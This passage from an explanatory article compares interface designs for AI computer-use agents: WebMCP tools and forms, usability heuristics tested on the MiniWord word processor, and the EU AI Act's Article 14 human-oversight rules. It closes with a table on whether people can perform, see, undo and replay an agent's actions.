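Each side identifies a problem that the other's solution doesn't solve. Better HTML would help an agent understand a page, but the agent would still have to click, wait and read the page again after each step. A JavaScript tool avoids those steps, but it helps someone using a screen reader only if they also use an agent.

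The W3C TAG had not reached a decision on WebMCP when it made an interim comment on 26 October 2026. It saw value in the proposal but worried that websites could offer functions that only agents can reach. People might have to ask an agent what a page can do, and some sites might eventually stop working with a mouse and keyboard. One member had also seen a demonstration where the developer put limits on a value in the model's instructions. Those limits belonged in the HTML form, where the browser would have applied them to people too.

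Some TAG members want the form version, which shows the person a filled-in form, finished before browsers release the JavaScript one. Developers have shown much less interest in forms so far. Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools in Chrome's trial and about 20,000 of form tools. Pages register their tools again when they reload, so a few busy shopping platforms could account for much of the difference, but form tools were still rare in the trial.

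### Improving the screen for both

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, propose changing the screen itself so that people and agents can both use it. They start from usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten widely used rules for interface design. Five of these help agents as they stand. For example, showing the available options instead of making users remember them helps an agent with a limited history. The other five can cause agents trouble, since a minimalist design may replace words with icons, and a brief message may vanish between two screenshots.

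Liu and colleagues add four rules to address these problems:

- Keep important information and labels visible, instead of showing them only when the pointer is over a button.
- Keep controls in the same place and make them work the same way throughout the program.
- Provide an explicit control for going forward, going back or recovering at each step.
- Write instructions as procedures that an agent can find and carry out.

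They tested the rules in MiniWord, a small word processor with 63 functions. The original version followed Nielsen's rules, and the revised versions had the same functions but also followed one or all of the new ones. In one revised version, for example, users turned a picture with buttons instead of dragging it. Three agents attempted tasks that depended on the changed parts, with these success rates before and after:

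| Rule added | Qwen3-VL | OpenCUA-7B | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible information | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| Stable controls | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| Controls at each step | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
| Usable instructions | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
| All four | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

With all four rules, Qwen3-VL and Agent-S3 also took about half as long, and OpenCUA-7B took a third less time.

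The agents' errors suggest why the rules helped. With visible labels, Agent-S3's failures to locate or use the right control fell from 42% to 12% of attempts, but its reasoning failures rose from 25% to 37%. Clearer labels evidently got the agent further into tasks that it then failed for other reasons.

These gains would probably be smaller in a typical program, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks that used the parts they had changed. The agents also used small models. Two had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the third used GPT-5.4-Mini to plan and a 7-billion-parameter model to find things on the screen. Stronger agents already handle crowded desktop programs far better than these agents handled the original MiniWord, so they have less to gain.

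The evidence that people would be equally happy with the revised screens is much weaker. Four volunteers, all researchers in computer science and AI, compared six screenshots of each version. They rated appearance, layout, how smoothly the interaction seemed to flow and overall usability, and mostly judged the versions equal. But they never used either one, so they couldn't experience, for example, that turning a picture with buttons might be slower than dragging it. Liu and colleagues also recommend a single clear path through a task, though they acknowledge that people may benefit from several.

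They want to keep one screen for both people and agents because they expect agents to assist people in most programs, not replace them. People would then need to understand the work, supervise the agent and step in, especially where safety and accountability matter. They accept APIs and commands as a reasonable alternative for software that people don't need to operate. Their rules could also be useful without an agent, since permanent labels help anyone who doesn't yet know what an icon means.

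### What the EU's AI Act requires

All of these proposals are voluntary for developers. In the European Union, however, Article 14 of the AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can get credit. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under the article, but one that books consultations generally would not.

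The article requires that the people in charge of oversight can understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar control. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

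Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The article doesn't require that a person be able to carry out the system's actions through the same interface, so a provider could use a shared screen, an approval queue or a separate control panel. It also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, or on how many errors they may miss before oversight stops being effective. Suppose an agent rejects 500 job applicants an hour and emails each of them. A stop button prevents further rejections, and the employer can reconsider earlier ones, but the applicants have already been sent the emails.

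### Four questions about each design

The designs differ in whether a person can perform each of the agent's actions, see its effect, undo it and replay the record, meaning go back through what happened step by step:

| Design | Perform | See | Undo | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen revised for agents | Yes | Usually, on the screen | If the program allows it | From saved screenshots and actions |
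| MCP server | Only if the service also has controls for people | In the reply, or by checking the service | If the service offers a way | From saved calls and replies |
| WebMCP form | Yes | Before submission, unless it is automatic | By editing before submission, then if the site allows it | From saved calls and replies |
| WebMCP JavaScript tool | Only if the page has a matching control | If the code updates the page | If the site offers a way | From saved calls and replies |
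| Agentic web interface | If developers build the translator | If developers build the translator | Not specified | Not specified |

A saved call to `bookSlot` contains the date, time and email address, but it doesn't show everything the page's code did with them. If the code also added the address to a mailing list, a reviewer would not see that in the call and might not see it in the reply. Running the call again to check could make a second booking. The reviewer needs a record of the effects as well as the request. According to the W3C TAG, WebMCP covers only the registration of tools, so keeping that record is up to the website, the browser or the agent's developer.

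Undoing an action takes more planning than showing it. None of the designs can reverse a booking unless the service allows cancellations, and an agent can't use a Cancel button that exists only in an email. Developers could pair each tool that changes something with one that reverses the change and one that reads the result, as ANIS does where it can.

With only modest changes, the booking page would do well on all four questions. Its developer could remove `toolautosubmit`, show the confirmed booking on the page with a Cancel button, add a matching `cancelSlot` tool for the agent, and keep a history that the person can open. The person would still have to notice that 19 May was the wrong Tuesday.
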